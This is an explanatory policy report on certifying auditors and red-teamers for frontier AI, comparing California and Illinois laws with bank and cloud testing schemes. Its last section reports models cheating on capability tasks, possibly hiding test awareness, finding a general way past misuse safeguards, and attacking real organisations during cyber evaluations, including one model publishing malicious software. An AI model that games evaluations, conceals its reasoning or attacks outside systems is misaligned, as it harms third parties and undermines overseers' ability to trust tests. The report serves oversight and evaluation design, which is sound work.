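AB 1405 is stricter, but it regulates auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires Marlow to follow its own safety framework, so a firm that Marlow hired to check this would have to register. A firm that only looked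 for dangerous capabilities probably wouldn't have to register.

It is unclear whether some red-teaming counts as a covered audit. Suppose Marlow's framework promises filters that block questions about nerve agents, and an outside team tries to get past them. The filters are arguably a system that Marlow needs for compliance, which would make the team's work a covered audit. It would help if the agency used its power to adopt regulations to settle this before 2029.

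Registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent. The auditor gives its business details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a description of up to 500 words. It must also submit its operating procedure, which lists the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about accuracy. An auditor with no certifications can still register. The law requires audit teams to have the necessary expertise collectively, but it includes no check of this before the agency issues a registration number.

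The rules on the audit itself are more useful. The auditor's report must cover the results and the evidence for them, ways to fix any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also disclose material gaps in the auditor's access, so if Marlow withheld its test logs, the auditor would have to say so. But the report goes to Marlow, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

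An auditor may not have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and may not audit its own work. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, but they could start one as soon as it ends. The version of the bill that the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed would have made them wait a year.

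Licensed accountants are exempt from these conflict and expertise rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The exemption makes sense for independence, where accountants have long experience, but an accountant's licence is no evidence that its holder knows how to test whether a model will help with bioweapons.

If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The auditor could then no longer sell covered audits. Losing an IVO designation would be less serious, since SB 813 doesn't stop undesignated firms from assessing models.

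The register may also be expensive. *AB 1405* (2025), by the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If only 20 auditors signed up and their registration fees had to cover $5 million a year, each would pay $250,000, which could keep out the small specialist groups that do some of this testing.

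### Licensed assessors in exchange for legal protection

SB 813 originally proposed a much bigger bargain. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the nonprofit Fathom as the bill's source. Dean Ball, a Fathom fellow, set out the theory behind the bill in April 2025.

Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies to audit it every year and certify that it meets the standards. In return, nobody could sue the developer over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully. The protection also would not cover a model that escapes from the developer's own systems, so it would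 not have helped OpenAI after the breach of Hugging Face.

Ball argues that a single government regulator would be too slow and uniform for AI, and that lawsuits would leave judges and juries with no particular expertise to set the first safety standards. Competing private bodies could try different methods, and developers could move to whichever worked best.

Developers could switch to the most lenient assessor, so assessors might compete by going easy on clients, as Bullock expects unsupervised auditors to do. Ball's main safeguard is the commission's power to revoke a negligent assessor's licence. Revocation would remove the legal protection from all of that assessor's clients, including those that had done nothing wrong.

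Suppose the protection is worth $200 million to Marlow, and a lax assessor has a 5% chance of losing its licence. Marlow's expected loss from choosing that assessor is

$$0.05 \times \$200\text{ million} = \$10\text{ million}$$

so Marlow should avoid it unless it would save Marlow more than that. If the chance of revocation is only 1%, the expected loss falls to $2 million and the lax assessor starts to look like a bargain. The safeguard therefore depends on the commission being willing to use it. If one assessor had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose nearly every leading developer to lawsuits at once, and the commission might well hesitate.

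Ball also suggests requiring assessors' staff to sell their shares in developers, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off assessors' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These safeguards would work even if the commission never revoked a licence, but they would shrink an already small pool of experts.

The first version of SB 813 followed the same plan, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces how the bill changed. Originally, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time, and their certification of a model would have given its developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. An amendment weakened this defence to a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. The bill stalled in 2025 and returned in January 2026 with a new state commission in charge and no presumption.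 Later amendments removed the commission too.

Under the enacted law, the state still designates private assessors, and developers are still free to ignore them. The assessors no longer certify models, and only the clause about evidence in court remains of the legal protection. Dropping the rest prevents a weak certificate from defeating a victim's lawsuit, but it also removes Ball's main safeguard against leniency, because an IVO's clients now have little to lose if California ends its designation.

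### Certifying a person, a laboratory or a result

Marlow's chemist, the laboratory where she works and the model she tests could each receive a formal statement of quality. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) already publish general standards for all three, and for company management.

| Subject | Existing standard | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
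|---|---|---|---|
| A person | ISO/IEC 17024, for bodies that certify people | The chemist passed a relevant exam | Whether she had enough time and access |
| A laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025, for testing laboratories | Its staff, methods and records are sound | Whether the model is safe |
| A model | ISO/IEC 17065, for bodies that certify products | The model met a published standard | Risks that the standard omits |
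| A company's management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001, with ISO/IEC 42006 for its auditors | The company has a working system for managing AI risks | What the model can do |

None of these includes an exam for frontier red-teamers or a pass mark for a frontier model. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories in general, including those that test drinking water, so an accreditor would need a separate technical scheme for AI.

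Accrediting laboratories looks like the best place to start, because an accreditor can check whether a laboratory insists on adequate time and access. Even an expert chemist learns little from one afternoon with a model that refuses every question. Certifying models will have to wait until experts agree on what counts as a safe result.

A scheme for frontier red-teaming would have to examine knowledge of the subject, such as chemistry or network security, and skill at drawing out what a model can do. It should also test whether the laboratory can spot a model that deliberately underperforms, and whether it reports failed attacks honestly. Suppose a team makes 100 independent attempts to extract a recipe and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because

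$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.05$$

which means that a model with a 3% success rate would survive all 100 attempts about one time in 20. A criminal who could make thousands of attempts would be happy with 3%.

After the breach of Hugging Face, safe containment should have its own exam. An examiner could plant a hidden route from the laboratory's test environment to a dummy server, then see whether an agent finds it, how quickly the staff notice and whether they can shut everything down. The examiner should also check whether the laboratory keeps logs that the agents can't alter and knows whom to warn. SB 813's nearest provision lists cybersecurity lapses among the reasons to consider ending an IVO's designation.

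Such certificates would have to expire quickly, because an exam based on the weaknesses of 2025's models would be a poor measure of a tester's ability to handle agents that can get onto the internet on their own.

### How sure can an auditor be?

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants audits to state how much confidence they justify. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the nonprofit in January 2026. *The Launch of AVERI* explains that the institute doesn't aim to become the auditor itself, although it plans some pilot audits.

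Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
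- AAL-3 would take still less on trust, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

Even the best audits available today can't rule out that a determined company is lying about something important. Marlow could, for example, give its auditor a tamer version of the model than the one it uses internally. With the levels, anyone reading the report could at least see that limitation. Illinois's law sets no such level, so two auditors could both comply with it after doing very different amounts of checking.

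To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They base this on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. They would also require cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Findings would lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major model update.

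Some of the contributors work for organisations that could win business from these rules, including METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, and the product-safety company UL Solutions. Their interest is a reason to have someone else decide who gets accredited. It doesn't make the proposals wrong, and these contributors know better than most people what access a tester needs.

### Should the mandate or the assessors come first?

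When AB 1405 was before the legislature in 2025, a coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it as premature. According to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, the coalition argued that AI auditing lacked settled standards and qualified people, so compulsory audits would be costly, inconsistent and possibly useless. It preferred to develop the field through voluntary assessments. The final law partly addresses these objections by starting two years later and requiring auditors to follow industry standards only where suitable ones exist.

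Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology think tank, makes a related argument about OpenAI's blueprint. She writes that the pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today" and that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or a model's ability to improve itself.

The reply is that few people will train for a job that nobody is required to pay for. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that certifying bodies will appear whatever legislators do, but will work much better if legislators set specific targets. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that California's two laws are a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

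The number of testers needed may be quite small. Suppose five leading developers each release four models a year, and each model needs 20 working days of outside testing for each of the EU Code's four specified risks. That makes

$$5 \times 4 \times 4 \times 20 = 1{,}600$$

team-days a year. A team that works 220 days a year could cover about an eighth of this, so eight teams would be roughly enough, or perhaps 16 once they had prepared the tests and written the reports. The difficulty is finding people who understand both nerve agents and language models, can pass a security check and don't already work for a developer.

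Khan instead suggests that, because there are so few developers, the government could test the models itself. This might be quicker to set up than a private market and would avoid having developers pay their own assessors. Government testers could also use classified information about weapons. But she acknowledges that the government would need to recruit them from the frontier laboratories, which pay far more.

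Demand for auditors is more likely to produce good ones when the work resembles something people already do, and compliance auditing does. Illinois can therefore reasonably begin its audits on 1 January 2028, even though California's IVO criteria aren't due until that day and California's register doesn't open until a year later.

Requiring accredited red-teamers on the same date would be a mistake because no accreditation scheme is in place. Either developers would be unable to comply, or an accreditor would have to approve almost anyone who applied. Funding a scheme now, accrediting the first laboratories and then making their use compulsory would be better, with government testers doing the work those laboratories can't cover.

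Legislators would also have to decide what happens when testers are too busy to finish on time. OpenAI's blueprint includes a separate government evaluation before release, but if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The check would be weakest when testers had the most models to examine. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead, which would delay some harmless models but would not let developers release a model just because there were too few testers.

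## How does certified testing work in banking and cloud services?

Large banks in the EU, and cloud companies that sell to US government agencies, already have to hire qualified outsiders to check their security. The EU judges testers mainly by experience and lets a supervisor reject a bank's choice. The US programme accepts assessments only from firms it has recognised.

### Which financial firms must undergo a test?

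Since 17 January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. The most important firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, a red team imitates real attackers and tries to break into the firm's live systems.

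The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the technical standards. It covers systemically important banks, the largest insurers and trading venues, the institutions that settle and hold securities, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority in charge can exempt a listed firm if the risk does not justify a test, or add others, such as a crypto company.

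### What must the testers prove?

DORA requires testers either to hold a certificate from an accreditation body in a member state or to follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework, so certification is not strictly required. However, the technical standards require external testers to show the bank copies of "appropriate" certificates, without naming any.

The rules on experience are much more precise. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments, and their firm must supply five references. The testers also need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, because a test attack on a live payment system could make it stop working.

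The European Central Bank (ECB) recommends no particular certificates in its *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) because the certificates available change over time. It tells banks to check whether an exam involves practical work or only multiple-choice questions, whether anyone supervises it, and whether the certificate expires. The answers to some exams are easy to find online, so the ECB advises banks not to rely on certificates alone. It also strongly recommends changing testers for every test.

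The ECB once expected a more formal system for vetting testers. *Red team providers*, part of an unofficial copy of its 2018 guidelines, recommends that banks leave the vetting to EU accreditation and certification bodies once those bodies have the capacity. Seven years later, the guidance still required each bank to vet its own testers.

Before signing a contract, the bank must send the authority evidence that the testers qualify, and it cannot hire them if the authority disagrees. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may use testers who don't meet all the criteria if it takes measures to reduce the extra risk.

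"Significant" banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves and finds that the firm has enough resources and no conflicts of interest. All members of an internal team must have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for at least a year. Every third test must use external testers, and a firm cannot meet this requirement by adding one consultant to its own team, because a mixed team counts as internal.

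### From notification to attestation

The ECB's TIBER-EU framework explains how to run these tests. It is not legally binding, but lawmakers required the technical standards to follow it. Suppose the ECB notifies Halden, a fictional bank classed as significant, that it must undergo a test.

| Date | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The ECB notifies Halden | |
| 1 June 2027 | Last day for Halden to submit its initial plan | 3 months |
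| 1 September 2027 | Last day to submit the scope | 6 months from notification |
| 20 September to 15 October 2027 | Threat intelligence | Typically about 4 weeks |
| 1 November 2027 | The attacks begin | Halden's plan |
| 24 January 2028 | The attacks end | At least 12 weeks |
| 21 February 2028 | Red team's report due | 4 weeks after the attacks |
| 3 April 2028 | Defenders' report and joint replay due | 10 weeks after the attacks |
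| 24 April 2028 | The authority confirms that both reports are complete | Assumed |
| 19 June 2028 | Summary of findings and repair plan due | 8 weeks from confirmation |

A small control team at Halden manages the test. The team proposes which critical functions to attack, and both Halden's board and the test manager the ECB has appointed must approve the scope. An outside intelligence firm then studies who might attack Halden and how, looking for things like leaked passwords and websites that imitate the bank's own. The head of the control team chooses at least three attack scenarios from the firm's proposals.

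During the attacks, the red team tries to reach agreed targets called flags, such as control of a payment system. Halden's security staff don't know about the test, because they would be more alert than usual if they did. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, so that the systems behind a strong barrier still get tested.

Afterwards the attackers and defenders replay the test together and explore attacks that the red team had no chance to try. Halden has to explain what caused each weakness and how it plans to fix it. The ECB's supervisors assess the results and the repair plan.

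Finally, the ECB issues an attestation, which confirms only that Halden ran the test according to the rules. Halden would receive one even if the red team captured every flag. If a leak had warned its defenders, however, Halden would not get an attestation, no matter how many attacks they stopped. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) allows a bank whose test has leaked to finish the exercise for its own benefit, but the exercise will not count as the compulsory test.

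The attestation must also state whether the bank used a provision cited as the second subparagraph of Article 5(3), but Article 5 has no third paragraph. This is probably a drafting error, and the intended reference is the exception in Article 7(2) that allows underqualified testers. If so, the attestation was meant to show other authorities relying on it that Halden's testers did not meet some of the criteria.

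### How does the US government use accredited assessors?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) authorises cloud services for use by US government agencies. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* traces the programme's use of outside assessors to a 2011 memorandum that called for consistent, independent assessments of cloud companies' security controls. The programme long called these assessors third-party assessment organisations (3PAOs) and now calls them independent assessment services.

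Before a firm can become an assessor, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) examines it against ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, and FedRAMP then decides whether to recognise it. A2LA requires applicants to spend at least a year in its cybersecurity inspection programme beforehand. Recognised firms are reviewed every year and fully reassessed on site every two years.

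According to ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP Requires 3PAO Assessment Teams to Complete A2LA Requirements*, individual assessors and penetration testers must also meet requirements for training, experience, certificates and technical proficiency. A team that mixes qualified and unqualified people is not allowed to inspect a cloud company. Firms must declare any foreign ownership, control or influence.

According to FedRAMP's 2012 description of the process, the cloud company chooses and hires its assessor. This gives the assessor an incentive to go easy on its client. But FedRAMP (2026) may not accept attestations from an unrecognised assessor, so a firm that loses its status can no longer do this work, unlike an AI assessor that loses its designation in California.

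Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Updates 3PAO Standards for Cloud Service Provider Assessments* (2023) describes rules under which a firm that lost its recognition had to requalify and comply with A2LA's standards for at least a year before applying again. A second revocation bars a firm permanently. The 2026 rules include this ban, but ExecutiveGov's *A2LA Updates Requirements for FedRAMP Recognized 3rd Party Assessors* reported it as part of an earlier update.

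### What did the 2026 reforms change?

FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules on 24 June 2026. Assessors must now verify every FedRAMP rule in each assessment, including hundreds of new ones. In return, FedRAMP tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", which are demands that aren't in its written requirements. This protects cloud companies from an assessor's personal preferences, but it also discourages assessors from pursuing dangers the rules don't cover.

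The requirements for becoming an assessor barely changed. FedRAMP calls only one change significant, a rule titled "Actually Do Assessments". The title suggests that some firms had kept their recognition while doing little or no assessment work.

FedRAMP is also changing how assessors report their findings. In a preview of its guidance, it asks them to summarise what they examined, what evidence they relied on, where the security failed and what remains in dispute. The cloud company includes these summaries in its own application, and the assessor must check that the company has not changed their meaning. At least one route to certification no longer requires a separate assessment plan or report. Schellman, an assessment firm, gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for cloud companies to meet most of the new requirements, so it is too early to judge their effects.

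### Do the schemes work?

There is little public evidence on test results under DORA. Under its articles on testing, the findings go to supervisors and no one has to publish them. The technical standards took effect only on 8 July 2025, according to the National Law Review. A test that began that day and followed Halden's timetable would have ended in late October 2026, so probably few banks had completed a compulsory test by December.

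The Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014 and publishes anonymised summaries of common weaknesses, such as poor access controls and staff who fall for phishing. The tests clearly find real problems, but it is harder to establish whether tested banks suffer fewer successful attacks afterwards, partly because supervisors choose the most important banks for testing, and these are also the most attractive targets.

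The Commission cites experience with earlier TIBER-EU tests as the reason the technical standards set a 12-week minimum and assign two test managers to each test. This evidence is practical and useful, but it comes from the administrators themselves and does not compare tested banks with untested ones.

The minimum team and duration give a rough idea of the cost. If three testers worked full time for 12 weeks, that would be

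$$3 \times 12 \times 5 = 180$$

person-days. At an assumed €1,500 a day, the attacks alone would cost €270,000, before the threat intelligence, the reports and Halden's own staff time. That is a small sum for a systemically important bank but would be a heavy burden for a small one, which helps explain why the EU limits the duty to important firms.

The rules also suggest that regulators worry about a shortage of testers. The Commission included the exception for underqualified testers because a bank might not find anyone who meets all the criteria. The ECB warns that small teams can run short of people during holidays or when staff leave, but neither source measures the shortage.

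When FedRAMP proposed revising its requirements for assessors, it acknowledged that recognised firms were still submitting substandard work. The proposal followed a strategy session with the assessors in the 2024 fiscal year, about 13 years after the memorandum that created the system. It included changes to the requirements for each role, the areas that training should cover, and exercises on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence.

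FedRAMP had little reason to exaggerate the problem, so its admission is credible. Accreditation didn't guarantee good work, even with regular reviews and a fairly stable set of security controls to check. Unaccredited firms might have done worse, though, so this doesn't show that accreditation is useless.

### What would carry over to frontier models?

Bank-style testing could be used on a frontier developer's own network with almost no changes. A red team could try to steal Marlow's model weights or get from its test environment to the internet, using methods that real attackers have used against other companies. It would be clear whether the team had captured a flag, such as copying the weights out. After the breach of Hugging Face, this seems the easiest part of DORA to borrow.

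Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is harder because experts have no settled list of what to look for. A red team that reaches Halden's payment system has clearly succeeded. If a team gets half a recipe for a nerve agent out of Marlow's model, a chemist still has to judge whether an amateur could supply the rest, and another chemist might disagree. FedRAMP's ban on ghost rules would fit badly here, since the most important finding might be a danger that nobody had written down.

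Frontier AI testing has no agreed pass mark, but neither does DORA, which still requires banks to undergo a test, explain their weaknesses and plan repairs. A law could require the same of Marlow without defining in advance how much chemical knowledge is too much. However, a supervisor would eventually have to decide whether a model with an unrepaired weakness could stay on sale, and would have less experience to draw on than a banking supervisor.

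Two practices from the bank tests have close equivalents in AI. The leg-up resembles giving evaluators a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Keeping the test secret from the defenders resembles keeping a model from detecting that it is in a test. But Halden can just not tell its staff, whereas a model may pick up clues from the test itself.

Frontier AI rules could not copy the experience requirements yet. A rule that demanded five years of testing models like ChatGPT would exclude almost everyone, because ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. A shorter period, combined with references and a practical exam, would make more sense. Changing testers every time would also be difficult because there are so few qualified teams and so few developers to employ them.

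DORA's timetable is also far too slow. Halden's test lasts almost 16 months, and Marlow might release several models in that time. Testing Marlow's security every three years could work, but each major new model would need its own, much shorter test.

The supervisor's role before the test begins may be the most useful feature to copy. Marlow chooses its own evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice, whereas the ECB can reject testers before a bank hires them and must approve the scope and the attack plan. This need not take a large staff. If developers released 20 frontier models a year and each test needed two managers, eight people could cover the 40 assignments by handling five each.

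## What do outside tests find and miss?

Outside testers have found weaknesses in frontier models, and developers have fixed some of them. But in 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during tests set up by one contractor, and some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months. Certification might have prevented the contractor's mistakes, but it would not have changed how the models behaved once they were online, which was more worrying than the mistakes.

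### What have outside testers found?

In 2025 Anthropic let two government bodies, CAISI in the US and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), attack its safeguards against misuse. The testers found a general way around the safeguards, and Anthropic redesigned part of its defences instead of just blocking that one attack. Anthropic says the testers' work "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic has reasons to flatter a government partner, so this praise is weaker evidence than its report of the flaw, which it had few reasons to invent.

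Public contests give testers less access but bring in many more of them. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan, with partners including AISI, offered prizes for making 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic settings. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report 1.8 million attempts in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Only about 3% of them, more than 60,000, succeeded, but when the researchers reused the strongest attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. Particular fixes are harder to trace to this contest than to the government tests.

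The nonprofit METR had much deeper access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, read the model's raw chain of thought, and see confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI agents. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without any person's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

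AISI got a more alarming result that summer, when models acted against real targets on the internet during a test. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using several models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Such actions occurred in ten runs, about 8%. AISI counted 19 in total, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into software that other people use.

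AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic had already paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models because of the contractor's tests. It resumed the evaluations under stricter rules for testers, including live monitoring of every run and a default ban on internet access.

### Too little time, and tests that are too easy

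The contractor was Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulated attacks. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reports that some of Irregular's tests take weeks. By comparison, the EU's Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time.

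A deadline of two or three days leaves little time to read what a model did. The runs in which Claude models attacked real systems each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. If a 34-hour run started at the beginning of a 48-hour evaluation, the testers would have 14 hours left to review it, along with thousands of other runs.

More time does not help if the test is too easy or the model cheats. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. OpenAI gave METR the final model, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards). METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

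The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is far above the roughly 16 hours beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable.

Suppose Marlow's model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It completes 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30.

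| Treatment of cheating | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Left out | 40 ÷ 70 | 57% |
| Counts as success | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |

Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first treatment but within it under the other two. No treatment is obviously right, because when a model cheats on a task, testers can't tell whether it could have done the task without cheating.

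OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR called OpenAI's own detection and reporting of cheating a positive sign about some of its safety practices. That may well be METR's honest view, but readers can't tell what the post would have included if OpenAI hadn't had to approve it.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

A model that can recognise a test might behave well only when tested. Apollo Research, which also had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model wrote that it was in a test far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without writing this down, and counting its statements cannot distinguish between the two.

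METR had raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it found some of the supporting claims weak, and recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognised tests and disguised its reasoning.

METR also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test in January. Anthropic found that incident only in August. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, but the lack of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed.

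### The Irregular incidents

In Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The environment was supposed to be closed, but Irregular had left it connected to the internet.

| Developer | What its models did | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attacked outside systems in four incidents involving four Claude models | At first mainly an operational failure; later also two faults in the models |
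| OpenAI | Broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target | Irregular's misconfigured environment |
| Meta | Broke into an outside organisation | A misconfiguration by its evaluator |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems | Inadvertent, according to Google; the same issue as the others, according to Irregular |

OpenAI's account comes from a post that Willison (2026) quotes, and Meta's from EDRM (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the developers in late July. Anthropic published its first account on 30 July, but Google's case became public only on 18 September.

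Anthropic discovered its cases because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days earlier, which led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. The earliest was in April. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the attacks.

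The first search also missed some transcripts. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, until Anthropic found it while gathering material for METR. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

#### One mistake, or several?

Irregular says the break-ins happened mainly because someone had left internet access open and the name of one fictional company matched a little-known real domain. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company corrected this the same day (EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026)). In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular said that what happened was not a "sandbox escape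 or a sophisticated cyber action".

The company also argues that all the cases came from "a single evaluation scenario" and were not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic's account supports him, because the three incidents it first disclosed involved three different scenarios. In August Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

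Constantin argues that the cases are mostly about managing a supplier, since a model that attacks targets in what it treats as an exercise is doing what the exercise required. Anthropic said much the same in July, but its later investigation makes that view hard to defend, at least for Mythos 5.

During one test, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site for programmers, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the model's biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open internet connection, and regrets relying on the model's stated beliefs.

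Anthropic's other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded its target was real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise based on these incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Such a test can't measure how often they would attack a real company.

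### Which failures could a certificate have prevented?

An exam for individual testers would probably have made little difference. Irregular's staff were experienced enough for the leading developers to hire them, and Irregular attributes the matching domain name to an oversight. Accrediting the laboratory could have helped more, if the accreditor had inspected how it set up and monitored its tests.

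| Failure | Could accrediting the laboratory have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| The test environment was open to the internet | Probably, if the rules required a check before every evaluation |
| A fictional target shared its name with a real domain | Probably, if the laboratory had to recheck names before each use |
| Anthropic's prompt wrongly said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to look | Only if the rules also applied to the developer |
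| Nobody noticed the break-ins for months | Possibly, if the rules required live monitoring |
| Models ignored signs that their targets were real | No |
| Seven weeks passed between Anthropic's disclosure and Google's | No, that would take a duty to report |

The practices Anthropic now asks outside cyber testers to follow cover the first four rows fairly well. Testers must verify that the environment is closed and have the model try to escape from it under supervision before the test begins. They must check that each challenge has a solution, because a model is more likely to look outside the environment when it can't solve the task. In the prompt, they should forbid the model to use the internet rather than only telling it that it has no access.

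An accreditor could inspect for most of the items on this list. It would judge compliance better than Anthropic, which wants the tests finished so that it can release its models. It would need to allow some exceptions, though. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a test without internet access may underestimate what a model could help them do.

AISI's July test is the best evidence against relying on accreditation alone. AISI is a highly experienced government institute that would almost certainly have passed any reasonable inspection. But its models attacked real targets because it had chosen to give them internet access and did not stop them in time. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the research group Palisade, told The Indian Express that government regulators, as well as private testers, need better safeguards.

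### What does a clean result prove?

When testers make a model do something harmful, they show that this version can do it under those conditions, but not necessarily how often it would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the Irregular tests is unlikely in ordinary use, because customers rarely tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have extra safeguards.

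A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret, particularly when failures are rare. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a tester would have a 61% chance of seeing no incident in 5,000 independent runs, by the calculation used earlier for failed attempts to extract a recipe. The tester would need about 30,000 runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Someone would also have to check every run, because a reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have a 99% chance of missing the only bad one.

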